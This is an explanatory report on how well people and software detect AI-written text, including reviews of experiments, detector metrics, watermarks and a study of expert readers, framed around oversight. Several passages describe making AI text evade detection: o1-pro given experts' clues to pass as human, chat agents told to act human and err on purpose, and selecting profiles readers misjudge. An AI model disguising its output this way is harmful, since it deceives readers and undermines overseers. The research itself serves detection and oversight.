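# Human ability to detect AI-written text and the consequences for oversight

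## What does it mean to detect AI-written text, and how is success measured?

Detecting AI-written text means working out whether a person or a language model wrote it. A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. By 2019, researchers were building tools to detect the output of early models such as GPT-2 (Geng and Poibeau, *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, 2025). The question reached a wider public after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By July 2026, a tenth of a random sample of English-language web pages showed signs of AI authorship, according to *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center analysis by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026).

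The answer matters for oversight, which here means people checking work or judging quality to catch errors, misconduct or unsafe behaviour. Much of that checking relies on written reviews, ratings and records, and the people who use them seldom see them being written.

### Where the traces come from

Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) describes how a language model writes text. The model scores each possible next token by its percentage chance of being the right one, given the text so far. The program picks a token, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be chosen, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

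Text made up of many likely word choices can differ overall from what people write. In *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, Sui (2026) gave 28 open-weight models the opening of a professionally written short story and compared the author's next sentence with the model's own. The same model then scored both sentences for surprise, a measure that rises as the probability of each token falls. The human sentences were two to four times as surprising. Because a model's own choices naturally score lower on this measure, Sui also used measures that subtract this advantage, and a gap remained. The gap was wider in models further trained to follow instructions.

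Models also pick up habits from training, because some kinds of writing are over-represented in the data and models overuse their features. Bestvater and colleagues name em dashes, lists of three and words such as "delve" and "testament". On web pages published since ChatGPT's release, em dashes appeared about twice as often in 2026 as in 2023.

The traces of AI writing vary. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, compared about 45,000 texts written by humans or by eight open-weight models and found that the AI texts had the more varied vocabulary. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found the opposite for news writing, where instruction-tuned models from 2025 used less varied words and grammar than journalists. Genre or choice of measure may explain the disagreement. AI text has no fixed list of telltale features. A simple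 classifier built on 14 features of style reached 92% accuracy across all the texts Shan and colleagues collected. On texts from GPT-OSS 120B, one of the larger models, it reached only 79%, where guessing would give 50%.

### Reading, running a detector, checking a mark

Detecting AI-written text by reading requires only the text and a person who has some idea of what to look for. That person can use clues other than style. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, studied Amazon reviews and found that customers pointed to authors who did not seem to exist and to chatbot replies left in the printed book.

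A detector is software that assesses whether AI wrote a text, using only the text itself and no help from the model's maker. Some detectors are trained on large collections of human and AI writing. Others use a language model to measure how predictable the text is. Both kinds need a reasonable amount of text and return a score that somebody must interpret.

Text can be checked for a mark only if the model's maker has added one. The mark can be a watermark, which is a statistical pattern in the model's word choices that someone with the secret key can test for, or signed metadata attached to the file. Google DeepMind's SynthID, for instance, adds a watermark by adjusting token scores as the model writes. A mark can be much stronger evidence than style that text is AI-written, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that a person wrote it, because some makers don't add marks and rewriting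 may remove them.

### What "90% accurate" leaves out

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, set out the standard measures. A detector gives each text a score *s* between 0 and 1, where a higher score means that AI authorship is more likely. Someone chooses a threshold τ, and the detector flags every text that scores τ or more. Two rates then describe its performance:

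- True positive rate = Pr(*s* ≥ τ, given that AI wrote the text), the share of AI-written texts that the detector correctly flags.
- False positive rate = Pr(*s* ≥ τ, given that a person wrote the text), the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags.

The same rates apply to a human judge who answers "AI" or "human". Raising the threshold lowers both rates or leaves them unchanged, so reducing false accusations usually means missing more AI text. The right threshold depends on which mistake does more harm. A university trying to avoid accusing honest students will want a high threshold, while a shopping site with many fake reviews may accept a lower one. Jabarian and Imas suggest setting the highest tolerable false positive rate in advance, such as 0.5%, and then comparing how much AI text each detector catches within that limit.

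Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, does not show this choice. The invented figures below describe three judges who each check 500 AI-written and 500 human-written texts.

| Judge | AI texts flagged | Human texts flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 400 | 0 | 80% | 0% | 90% |
| Even-handed | 450 | 50 | 90% | 10% | 90% |
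| Eager | 500 | 100 | 100% | 20% | 90% |

The eager judge wrongly accuses a hundred writers and the cautious judge accuses none, yet both are "90% accurate".

Another common measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, so 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance. A detector with an excellent AUROC can still make many mistakes if its user sets the threshold badly.

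Accuracy also depends on the base rate, the share of AI-written texts among the texts being checked. If one text in ten is AI-written, a program that never flags anything is 90% accurate. The base rate also affects how likely a flagged text is to be AI-written. Real base rates vary widely. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on more than a third of dated pages published since ChatGPT's release, but on only about 1% of pages from .edu and .gov sites.

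Those percentages come from a detector with a threshold of 0.2. The methodology for Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* reports that the detector flagged around 1% of pages collected before ChatGPT existed, most of them presumably false positives. The estimate for .edu and .gov sites is not far above that 1%. Pew also ran a second detector on 62,370 of the pages, and the two agreed on 96% of them. Because both labeled most pages human, the published figures imply that they would have agreed on roughly 90% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is complete, was 0.61.

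### How experiments differ from ordinary reading

Researchers have tested human judges on texts as varied as restaurant reviews and surgical manuscripts. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 such studies, covering text, images and voices. The judges ranged from crowd workers to two expert poets.

In the simplest design, a judge sees one text at a time and labels it human or AI. Researchers often make half the texts AI-written, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy. Labeling every text human also gives 50%, so overall accuracy is less informative than the two error rates, which are the share of human texts labeled AI and the share of AI texts labeled human. Most places where people read don't have an even split. On government websites, for example, far less than half the text is AI-written.

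Other experiments present texts in pairs. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), a Czech experiment, participants saw a human and an AI text together and had to tell which was which. They only had to rank the two texts, so the share of correct answers is the human counterpart of AUROC. A general tendency to answer "human" doesn't lower the score, because participants must give each label to one text. However, they know that exactly one of the two texts came from a machine, which no ordinary reader knows.

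Judges who must choose which of two texts a human wrote will pick one even when the question has no correct answer. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), people wrote opinion pieces on remote work with a chatbot available, and the researchers warned half of them that an AI detection tool would analyse their writing. Other participants then received one piece from each group and had to pick the one "written by a human", although both writers could have used the chatbot.

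Telling people to look for AI may matter most. Ramos's review includes an experiment by Kober, Streit and Wood in which participants conversed with a partner who was sometimes an AI system. Accuracy was 85% among those who knew beforehand that this might happen and 52% among those who did not. With only 21 participants, the size of that gap is very uncertain, but a larger study also suggests that people rarely suspect AI unless prompted. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) asked 647 American adults to imagine receiving an email and give their impression of its sender. Some were told that AI had written it, some that the sender had, and some that it could be either. Those told nothing about AI judged the sender almost exactly as if the message were human-written, even though 46% of the whole sample had used AI tools to write messages in the previous two weeks. According to the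 University of Michigan's account of this research, people who used AI themselves were little or no more suspicious.

Zhu and Molnar measured whether people think to ask if a text was written by AI, not whether they can recognise AI text when asked to. This matters for oversight because being able to recognise AI text does not help overseers who never consider whether a text is AI-written.

The reviews Dibia analyzed give some indication of how often readers suspect AI authorship without being asked about it. Among 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers, 4.4% raised the possibility; for books about generative AI, the share was 35%. Nobody knows which of these books a model wrote, so the reviews cannot be used to measure accuracy. Researchers running experiments do know which texts a model wrote, but they prompt readers to consider the question.

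### Text with two authors

So far each text has had one author, but much real text has more than one. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, in which about two-thirds of writing requests asked the model to modify the user's own text by editing, translating or criticising it. Text that a person and a language model both shaped in this way is called mixed text.

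When a person writes one paragraph and a model writes the next, each word has one author, and a detector can look for the boundary. Paraphrased text is harder to label. If a person writes a paragraph and a model replaces every word with a synonym, the ideas and their order are the person's but the wording is the model's, so neither "human" nor "AI" describes the paragraph or any sentence in it.

Labelling texts as either human or AI remains a problem even with a definition, because definitions differ on how much machine involvement counts. Geng and Poibeau quote one that covers any text "produced, modified, or extended by a machine", which would include a letter corrected by a grammar checker. Others cover only text that a model generates. The choice of definition changes a detector's score. Thai and colleagues tested Fast-DetectGPT, an openly available detector, on a collection of human,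 AI-edited and fully AI-generated texts. Its accuracy was 69% when any AI involvement counted as AI and 91% when only full generation did, with the threshold reset for each task.

Shan and colleagues had three open-weight models edit human writing and found that the results had different statistical patterns from text the models wrote from scratch, not just weaker versions of the same ones. Their 14 features of style distinguished edited from generated text almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98, but were less effective at distinguishing edited from human text, at 0.80. A version of the EditLens detector reached 0.97 on the second task. Editing therefore leaves traces, but a tool built to find fully generated text may test for the wrong ones.

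Researchers have responded by asking how AI was used in a text. EditLens estimates how heavily AI has edited a text, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *MixDetect* (2026) tries to locate the editing word by word. *Beyond the Final Actor* (2026) separates the creator from the editor, which gives four classes: human text, AI text, human text polished by AI, and AI text altered to seem human. Researchers using these schemes must still decide what counts. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) notes that editing can bring a text closer to its author while it still measures as machine-like, so the verdict depends on whether the target is closeness to the author or similarity to machine text. Institutions make an equivalent decision when they set policy, since a teacher may welcome AI proofreading but forbid an AI-written essay.

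### Who wrote it, and whether it is right

Identifying who wrote a text doesn't establish whether it is correct, since a person can write a confident review full of mistakes and a language model can write one that catches a real error. Readers nevertheless confuse the two judgments. Dibia found that some reviewers used "AI-generated" as shorthand for generic or shallow writing. Readers who do this will miss good AI text and suspect people who write badly.

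Ramos argues that authorship often should not matter, and that the methods and results in a scientific manuscript deserve the same scrutiny whether a person or an AI wrote the text. This is persuasive when readers can check the content independently, but less so when the text is a kind of testimony. In a restaurant review, "The soup was cold" is useful only if somebody ate the soup. Ramos does make an exception for fabricated customer reviews.

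Much oversight resembles testimony. Zhu and Molnar point out that writing works as a signal partly because it takes effort, so readers learn something about a person who took the trouble to write a cover letter or an apology. Similarly, a journal editor gives weight to a review because a specialist supposedly read the manuscript and thought about it. The editor can verify some of the comments, but asked for a specialist because other points were beyond the editor's competence. An investigator reading an incident record relies on its author having been there. When a company collects human ratings of a model's answers, it is paying for people's opinions, so a rating from another model is the wrong kind of evidence even if most people would have agreed with it.

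## How well do ordinary readers tell AI text from human text?

People with no special experience are usually only a little better than guessing at telling whether a person or a language model wrote a text. In the larger experiments since 2021, average accuracy has mostly been between 47% and 66%, where guessing gives 50%. Some readers do far better. The frequent ChatGPT users in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) were highly accurate on articles on which non-experts scored near chance, and the 19 annotators in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2026) averaged 87.6% across nine languages.

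### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could recognise text from OpenAI's GPT-3, released the year before. They paid 780 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge five passages each. The passages were stories, local news articles or recipes, and each worker saw human texts mixed with texts from either GPT-3 or the older GPT-2. Workers were right 57.9% of the time when the AI texts came from GPT-2, but only 49.9% of the time when they came from GPT-3. Accuracy fell most for stories, from 62% to 48%.

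Half the texts shown to the GPT-3 groups were AI-written, but the workers answered "human" about two thirds of the time. They correctly identified between 34% and 37% of the AI texts, depending on the genre.

Clark and colleagues also asked workers to explain their judgments and sorted 150 of the explanations from the GPT-3 groups. Comments on form, such as spelling, grammar or tone, were nearly twice as common as comments on content. These features were unlikely to help because GPT-3 already wrote fluently, though one worker claimed that AI usually has terrible grammar. Workers also interpreted the same features in opposite ways, with some taking spelling mistakes as proof of a machine and others as proof of a person.

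Brief training made little difference. Clark and colleagues gave 1,170 new workers written advice on what to look for, three practice texts with explanations, or three human and AI texts side by side. The practice texts helped most, raising accuracy to 55%, but the improvement was not statistically significant in any one genre. The training took only a few minutes, so the result does not rule out gains from longer practice.

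### The cues that mislead readers

Readers may fail to recognise AI text because it contains no usable clues or because they rely on the wrong ones. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) tried to separate these explanations in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*. Six experiments with 4,600 participants compared real short self-descriptions from job, dating and home-rental sites with ones generated by customised language models that predate ChatGPT. In the three main experiments, accuracy was between 50% and 52%. It was 51.6% when participants were paid for correct answers, and 51.2% when they were told after each answer whether they were right.

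The participants were right only half the time, but they agreed with each other slightly more often than chance would produce. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure like Cohen's kappa that allows for many judges, was 0.07. They must therefore have shared some habits of judgment that do not work, rather than guessing at random.

Jakesch and colleagues looked for those habits by asking 1,300 other people to mark profiles that seemed nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical, without asking who wrote them. They used software to measure further features, such as word length and the use of "I". They then calculated how each feature related to readers' verdicts and, separately, to the true author.

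| Feature of the profile | Odds that readers answered "AI" | Odds that AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | 10.5% higher | 23% higher |
| Repetition | 8% higher | 47% higher |
| Grammatical problems | 5% higher | 15% lower |
| Long words or rare word pairs | Higher | Lower |
| First person or family topics | Lower | No clear difference |

Readers correctly took nonsense and repetition as signs of AI text, but they gave repetition too little weight. They associated bad grammar and unusual vocabulary with the wrong kind of author. They also took mentions of family as a sign of human writing, although the models wrote about family as often as people did.

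A simple rule that used only nonsense and repetition identified the author with 58.8% accuracy. Jakesch and colleagues treat this as what participants could have achieved by ignoring the misleading cues. The comparison slightly favors the rule, because it combined the opinions of two or three people per profile, while each participant judged alone. Since 58.8% is still low, both explanations seem to hold for these models: the profiles contained few clues that people could notice, and readers lost the benefit of those few by also relying on misleading ones.

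Readers' shared mistakes are also predictable, so someone who wants to deceive them can exploit those mistakes. Jakesch and colleagues trained software on the participants' verdicts and used it to select AI-written profiles that people were likely to judge human. New participants judged 65.7% of the selected profiles to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles people had written. For job profiles, the figure for the selected texts reached 71%. The software chose from profiles the models had already written, so the models did not have to write any better.

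### When AI poems seem more human than poets' own

In Porter and Machery's *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), readers judged AI poems to be human more often than poems by real poets, even though nobody had selected the best AI poems. Porter and Machery took five poems by each of ten well-known poets, from Chaucer to the living American poet Dorothea Lasky. They asked ChatGPT 3.5 for a short poem in the style of each poet and kept the first five results. Each of 1,634 participants then judged five poems by one poet and five ChatGPT imitations of that poet.

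Participants who judged whether poems were by poets or by ChatGPT were right 46.6% of the time, slightly but reliably below chance. The five poems they least often called human were all by poets, and four of the five they most often called human were by ChatGPT.

A second experiment, with 696 new participants, suggests why. People rated the AI poems about one point higher than the human poems for overall quality on a seven-point scale. They also rated any poem lower when told that AI had written it. Porter and Machery conclude that readers enjoyed the AI poems because the poems were simpler, and took this enjoyment as a sign of a human author because they expected AI to write badly. In their view, readers also mistook difficult passages in the human poems for nonsense generated by AI.

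Rhyme may have contributed too. Every line rhymed in 89% of the AI poems but in 40% of the human ones, and participants seem to have seen rhyming as a human skill. When Porter and Machery controlled for rhyme, length and similar features, the difference shrank and no longer met the strict significance threshold they had set in advance.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis disputed the quality of the AI poems in a reply, *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). His criticism is compatible with the main result, since inexperienced readers may well like banal poems, and about 90% of the participants read poetry a few times a year or less. The comparison is also unusual because Chaucer and T. S. Eliot are harder to read than emails and product reviews, so readers of everyday text have less reason to mistake human writing for nonsense.

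### What a review of 30 studies can support

Ramos's review is the broadest summary of recent work, covering experiments published in 2025 and early 2026. Its 30 studies yielded 34 estimates of accuracy, 24 of them for text. Only two of the 24 were clearly above 50%. One came from 576 Hungarian readers, who were right 66% of the time about whether a person or an AI had written a narrative text. The other came from the experiment by Kober, Streit and Wood in which participants knew they might be talking to a chatbot.

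Ramos looked separately at seven studies of professional and academic writing, such as application statements, student essays and research manuscripts. Average accuracy in these studies, weighted by number of raters, was 58%.

The studies' own conclusions were mostly pessimistic. Across text, images and voices, 17 studies with 2,285 participants reported no confidence that people do better than chance. Six studies with 916 participants concluded that they do. The others took no clear position.

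These totals warrant caution for several reasons. Ramos worked alone and searched only Scopus, which covers computer science conferences and preprints less completely than journals. The search returned 22,541 records in order of relevance, and Ramos stopped after screening the first 1,200 because the last hundred of those contained nothing eligible. That rule is sensible if the database sorts well, but the review omits *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, whose accurate readers would have shifted the totals toward successful detection. Ramos also did not tabulate which model wrote the texts in each study, so the review cannot show whether newer models are harder to recognise.

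The confidence intervals matter more. An interval gives the range of true accuracies that fit a result reasonably well, and Ramos counted an estimate as above chance only if the whole interval lay above 50%. Ramos's intervals are very wide because they use the number of raters as the sample size, as if each rater had judged a single text. For example, 17 members of a medical school admissions committee correctly judged whether personal statements were written by AI or a person 56% of the time. The interval runs from about 34% to 76%, so the true accuracy could plausibly be worse than guessing or as high as three in four.

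The method gives an even stranger result for a study of applications to a physical therapy program. The study's two raters were 97% and 99% accurate, but with a sample size of two, the interval extends down to about 33%. Their nearly perfect score is therefore among the 22 text estimates that are not clearly above chance, as is the perfect score of two expert poets.

Counting every judgment as a separate observation would err in the other direction, because one person's judgments reflect the same habits and experiments often reuse the same few texts. Ramos could not do much better, since most of the studies published only totals. But the review supports the claim that most experiments have not shown that people beat chance, which is weaker than the claim that people perform at chance. For example, in one study, 63 German university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written thesis excerpts and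 64% of human ones, which the paper describes as slightly better than chance. Ramos lists the study among the 17 that reported no confidence in people's ability to tell the two apart.

The 58% average is also based on only 178 raters. Of these, 123 come from two studies, the one of German lecturers and one of trainee teachers who scored 49.9% on school essays. Only 28 were reviewers judging research manuscripts or abstracts.

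### News stories and ten genres

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgments of short news texts from 1,054 people. Participants used one slider to rate whether a person or a machine had written the text, and another to rate whether the news was real or fake. The AI texts came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 2 13B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. The average authorship rating was almost the same for human and AI texts. Readers found texts from Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, which are small enough to run on a personal computer, about as hard to identify as those from GPT-4o.

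This result is weaker evidence that readers failed than it first appears. About 98% of the texts were AI-written, because Loth and colleagues mainly wanted to compare models with each other. If the judgments followed the same proportions, only around 46 were of human writing. With so few, the experiment could easily have missed a modest ability to tell AI text from human text. The published counts are also inconsistent. Each of the 1,054 participants reportedly judged at least five texts, which would make more than 5,000 judgments, well above the published total.

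A later paper from the same team, Loth, Kappes and Pahl's *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), reports results separately for true and false news. It covers 2,438 judgments by 504 people on the same website and adds Phi-3-mini as a seventh model. Readers recognised AI-written news as AI-written 58.6% of the time when it was false and 44.6% of the time when it was true.

Readers may assume that news they disbelieve was written by a machine. They would then correctly identify false AI text and mistake truthful AI text for human writing, without noticing any sign of who wrote either. Measuring how often they attribute false human-written stories to machines would test this explanation. The size of the gap in accuracy between false and truthful AI text is also doubtful, because the paper reports 58.4% accuracy for all AI text, which would require nearly all of it to have been false.

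If the pattern is real, an overseer who suspects AI only when something looks wrong will accept a model's accurate report as a person's.

In Loth and colleagues' later data, accuracy was also higher for slower answers. Readers identified the author correctly in 47.8% of answers given within 34 seconds, the median time, and in 56.4% of slower answers. The researchers did not assign people to read quickly or slowly, so more careful readers or easier texts could account for the difference.

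*TURING* (Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues, 2026) has one of the better designs for estimating how well ordinary readers do when half the texts are AI-written. Its 214 participants judged 500 texts in ten genres, half by people and half by language models. After the researchers removed low-quality responses, about 59% of the remaining 7,943 judgments were correct. Participants leaned slightly towards answering "human". They did better on structured, factual formats than on more complex genres, and their accuracy also depended on which model had written the text.

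Practice barely helped, with a learning effect of 0.1 to 0.2%. Two software detectors reached 88% on the same collection.

Ordinary readers probably have some ability to detect AI text, but 59% accuracy is of little use for judging a single document. Suppose a reader correctly identifies 59% of AI texts and 59% of human texts, and one text in ten is AI-written. Among 1,000 texts, this reader would flag 59 of the 100 AI texts and 369 of the 900 human ones. Only about 14% of the flagged texts would be AI-written, compared with 10% of texts picked at random.

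### What a warning changes

Participants in most of these experiments knew to expect some AI text. In the experiment by Kober, Streit and Wood, accuracy was 85% when participants were told to expect AI text and 52% when they were not.

All 21 participants were women. Even if all of them had taken part in both conditions, Ramos's method would give intervals of about 64% to 95% with the warning and 32% to 71% without it. These overlap, so the true benefit of the warning could be much smaller than 33 points. Participants also held a conversation, so they could ask a test question if they were suspicious, which someone reading a finished report cannot do.

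A much larger experiment supports the lower of the two figures. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) put 786 people into three-person text chats without telling them that some teammates might be AI agents. The groups spent ten minutes planning a film plot, discussing an ethical dilemma or ranking items for survival in winter. Afterwards, the participants labeled 31.7% of the AI agents and 27.6% of the people as AI, a difference too small to rule out chance. Participants who knew more about AI did no better.

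The chats did contain clues. In groups of two people and one agent, a statistical model picked out the agent 95% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. It used features such as the agent's more varied vocabulary, more positive tone and less frequent use of small grammatical words like "the" and "of". The comparison with human participants favours the model, because it had learned from other chats labelled with the correct answers, while participants had only their first impressions.

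Still, participants tended to take a conversational style as a sign of a person, even though the agents were more conversational than the people were. Yan and colleagues had instructed the agents to write casually, show uncertainty and make occasional mistakes. As with the dating and job profiles, readers took text to be human-written when it matched their idea of a human writer.

Yan and colleagues did not include a group that knew about the agents in advance, so their experiment cannot show how much a warning would have helped. A warning is clearly not enough by itself, because suspicious readers look for clues but still don't know which ones to trust. In experiments by Clark and colleagues and by Jakesch and colleagues, participants knew that AI had written some of the texts and still scored close to 50%.

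Warnings may also help writers make their text look slightly more human. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, judges made 1,999 choices about which of two texts was human-written. In 54.1% of them, they chose the text whose writer had expected an AI detection tool to be used.

### Newer models

Much of this evidence concerns old models. The poems came from ChatGPT 3.5, and the newest models in Loth and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o and Phi-3-mini, date from 2024.

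Research on 2026 models has mostly tested experts and software. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), four expert reviewers read 32 research proposals without knowing how many were AI-written. They flagged 84% of the ChatGPT proposals, 81% of the DeepSeek ones and 72% of the Claude ones. Claude Opus 4.8 classified all 32 correctly. The reviewers' scores probably overstate how well an ordinary reader would do, because they knew the field and could compare the proposals.

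Newer AI text still contains detectable traces. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, found that Gemini 4 Carbon catches 97% of fully AI-written texts and almost never flags human ones. It is harder to predict whether people can notice those traces. Readers' accuracy fell by eight points between GPT-2 and GPT-3, but Loth and colleagues found little difference among models of very different size and age. Readers who rely on misleading cues may do equally badly with a weak model and a strong one.

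## Why are some readers far more accurate than others?

The most accurate readers in published experiments regularly work with language model output, as editors who use ChatGPT or as researchers who study AI text. This practice seems to teach them which patterns are typical of AI text, while other readers guess and are often wrong. The clearest evidence comes from *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), which compared both kinds of reader.

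### Finding the experts

Russell and colleagues collected 150 English non-fiction articles from eight American publications, including National Geographic and the New York Times. A language model wrote a counterpart to each article from its title, subtitle and approximate length, so that readers could not use the topic to tell which articles were AI-written. Freelancers read the 300 articles in five rounds of 60, half of them AI-written, in random order and without titles. They labeled each article "human" or "AI", highlighted clues and wrote a paragraph explaining their choice. They never learned which of their answers were right.

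Five freelancers took part in the first round, in which GPT-4o wrote the AI articles. Four had never used language models or had used them only for tasks other than writing. They caught 56.7% of the AI articles but also flagged about 52% of the human ones as AI, so their "AI" verdicts were barely better than guessing. The fifth, who edited AI-generated text every day, judged 58 of the 60 articles correctly.

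Russell and colleagues then looked for more people like the fifth. They tested ten more freelancers, all writers or editors who often used language models, on five articles that had fooled most of the original group. Five of the ten got at least four right and went on to the full 60 articles, where four of them reached the required 90% accuracy. These four and the original editor became the five "experts". In the GPT-4o round, the experts caught 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the human ones.

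Those first-round figures are high partly because the entry requirement excluded anyone who scored below 90%. The later rounds are a fairer test because they used new articles. The experts did about as well on the next two sets, catching 94% and 95% of the AI articles on average.

The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its recruitment results support. Six of the ten experienced recruits did not qualify, although some may have been unlucky because the first test was short and difficult. One of the four weak readers in the original group also used ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama daily, but worked in finance and did not use them for writing. Practice with AI prose therefore seems more useful than practice with AI in general. It may not fully explain the difference in accuracy, because people who are already sensitive to prose style are also more likely to become editors.

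### One expert fails and the vote holds

The later rounds became harder. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the second set of AI articles. For the third, GPT-4o paraphrased its own work sentence by sentence. OpenAI's o1-pro, a reasoning model released during the experiment, wrote the fourth. For the fifth, Russell and colleagues paid the experts to list the clues they looked for, gave o1-pro a guide based on those lists and told it to write articles that would pass as human. The paper calls this "humanization".

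The table gives the percentage of AI articles that each judge caught. The last column gives the percentage of human articles wrongly flagged, averaged over the five rounds.

| Judge | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro humanized | Human articles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 96.7 | 100 | 100 | 96.7 | 90.0 | 6.7 |
| Expert 2 | 96.7 | 80.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 | 86.7 | 12.0 |
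| Expert 3 | 86.7 | 100 | 93.3 | 16.7 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Expert 4 | 90.0 | 96.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 6.0 |
| Expert 5 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 1.3 |
| Majority of the five | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96.7 | 100 | 0 |
| Pangram, humanizer version | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96.7 | 2.7 |
| GPTZero | 100 | 96.7 | 100 | 76.7 | 46.7 | 0.7 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 100 | 96.7 | 56.7 | 86.7 | 23.3 | 2.0 |
| Binoculars | 100 | 93.3 | 60.0 | 73.3 | 6.7 | 1.3 |

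Expert 3 had been among the best readers of Claude's articles, but caught only five of the 30 by o1-pro and none of the humanized ones. This expert had come to treat contractions, slang and words such as "just" and "actually" as signs of human writing, and o1-pro used them freely. Expert 2, who relied heavily on a mental list of words that ChatGPT overuses, missed 20% of the AI articles in the Claude round and wrongly flagged 30% of the human ones. An institution relying on either expert alone would have had no warning of these failures.

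The majority vote was wrong about one of 300 articles, an o1-pro article about the search for a ninth planet. The three experts who paid most attention to vocabulary and sentence structure found too few clues in it.

Simple arithmetic explains much of this success. A vote of five is right when at least three judges are right. If each judge is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, the probability of a correct vote is

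*p*⁵ + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + 10*p*³(1 − *p*)².

The three terms are the probabilities that exactly five, four and three judges are correct. With *p* = 0.927, they are 0.685, 0.270 and 0.042, which add up to about 99.7%. The vote would miss about one AI article in 290, compared with one in 14 for a single judge.

Real judges' errors may not be independent. If all five made their mistakes on the same articles, the vote would be right only 92.7% of the time, the same as one judge. Shared mistakes are plausible because the experts often looked for the same words, so a model that avoided those words could fool several of them at once. But the experts also used different clues, which makes shared mistakes less likely. Expert 1 noticed names that models overuse, Expert 4 looked at how specific the details were, and Expert 5 considered whether the quotations sounded like speech.

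By a rough estimate from the scores in the table, the vote would have made about 1.3 errors across the 300 articles if the experts' errors had been random within each round and independent of each other. It made one. Strongly shared errors would probably have produced more, but a single error is too little data to rule out a moderate overlap.

Voting helps little unless the individual readers already have some skill. By the same formula, five readers like the original non-experts would together catch 62% of AI articles and wrongly flag 53% of human ones. The experts' vote wrongly flagged none of the 150 human articles, but it could still sometimes accuse an innocent writer, because that result is consistent with a true false positive rate of up to about 2%.

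Among the software detectors, only the version of Pangram trained on humanized text caught as many AI articles as the vote did, and it wrongly flagged four human articles. The others did well on unaltered GPT-4o and Claude articles but poorly on humanized ones. Russell and colleagues gave GPT-4o the experts' guide and asked it to judge the articles. It caught 78% of the AI articles but wrongly flagged nearly 11% of the human ones.

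That last comparison is out of date. Desai and colleagues tested 72 models on judging who wrote the prose in varied documents, and accuracy rose from 55% for GPT-4o to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. People are also slower and more expensive. Each expert read eight to twelve articles an hour and cost about $2.80 per article, so having five experts judge one article cost about $14.

### What the experts noticed

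The non-experts had poor theories about AI writing. They took any "fancy" word as a sign of AI, while experts looked for particular words such as "testament" and "crucial". They expected models to make more grammatical errors than people, but people make more. Participants in Jakesch and colleagues' experiments with online profiles made the same mistake. The non-experts also attributed neutral writing to AI, which led them to flag many ordinary news articles.

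Vocabulary appeared in 53% of the experts' explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, originality in 24% and quotations in 22%. Some of the clues were quite specific:

- Either "Emily" or "Sarah" appeared in 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude ones.
- Quoted experts in AI articles all spoke in the same way, and in the same style as the article around them.
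- Journalists kept writing "says", while models switched to "notes" and "explains".
- AI articles tended to end with an optimistic summary, while human articles often just stopped.

Paraphrasing made typical AI vocabulary a more prominent clue. The experts mentioned it in 88% of their explanations of paraphrased articles, compared with 70% for GPT-4o articles that had not been paraphrased. GPT-4o did the paraphrasing, so it probably reintroduced words it tends to overuse. Humanization removed more of these words but left other habits, such as giving nearly every source a title like "Dr." or "Prof."

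None of these clues is proof that a text is AI-written. When the experts wrongly flagged a human-written article, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because a journalist had written "delve" or "crucial".

### Nineteen researchers and nine languages

A second study, *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), found an average accuracy of 87.6% in a larger group of experienced readers. The study aimed to find the upper limit of human performance. Its 19 annotators were students and researchers in language technology, and each judged texts in their native language. Six were undergraduates who had spent a year or two researching how to detect AI text. Together, the annotators judged nearly 9,000 examples from 16 datasets, with AI texts from 11 models, including GPT-4o.

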